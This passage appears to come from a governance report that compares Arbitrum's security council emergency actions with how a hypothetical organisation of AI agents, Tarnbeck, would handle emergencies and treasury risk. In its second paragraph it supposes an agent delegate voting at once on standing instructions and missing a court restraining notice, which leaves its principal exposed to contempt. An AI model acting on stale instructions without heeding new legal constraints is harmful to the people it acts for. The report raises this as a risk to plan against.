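AI agents could have shortened parts of these episodes. An agent could trace stolen funds, draft the repair or compare a transaction with its description, which is how the delegate found the missing 0.05 ETH. In May, preparing and reviewing the repair took nearly all of the 66 hours, so faster software work would have helped. In April, much of the time went to deciding whether the council should act at all. Agents might have set out the arguments sooner, but nine people would still have had to take responsibility for the decision.

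An agent delegate could have missed the restraining notice in the first poll, because the notice arrived while voting was under way. Suppose a member had told an agent to support any proposal that returned stolen money to its owners, and the agent voted as soon as the poll opened. A human delegate who read the forum could reconsider and abstain, but the agent might never look at the proposal again. In a binding vote, that could have serious consequences for the member, because a court cannot punish an agent for contempt and would look to its principal instead. Standing instructions should therefore tell an agent to keep checking a proposal until voting closes, and to ask its principal if a legal notice appears.

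The cases also differ from most emergencies that an organisation of agents would face. Arbitrum's council acted against outsiders who had stolen money, and nobody defended the thieves. When Tarnbeck freezes one of its own agents, the agent may be doing useful work for a member who objects. A nearly unanimous vote like the one in May, with 193 million tokens in favour and 4,050 against, would be less likely.

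An organisation that keeps its treasury on a network such as Arbitrum also accepts the network's emergency powers. If Tarnbeck held its $4 million there, nine people it had not chosen could move the money without Tarnbeck's keys. They would probably do so only after a theft, and Tarnbeck might welcome it. But Tarnbeck could not prevent the move through its own charter, votes or council, and it would have to win a vote among Arbitrum's token holders to get the money back.
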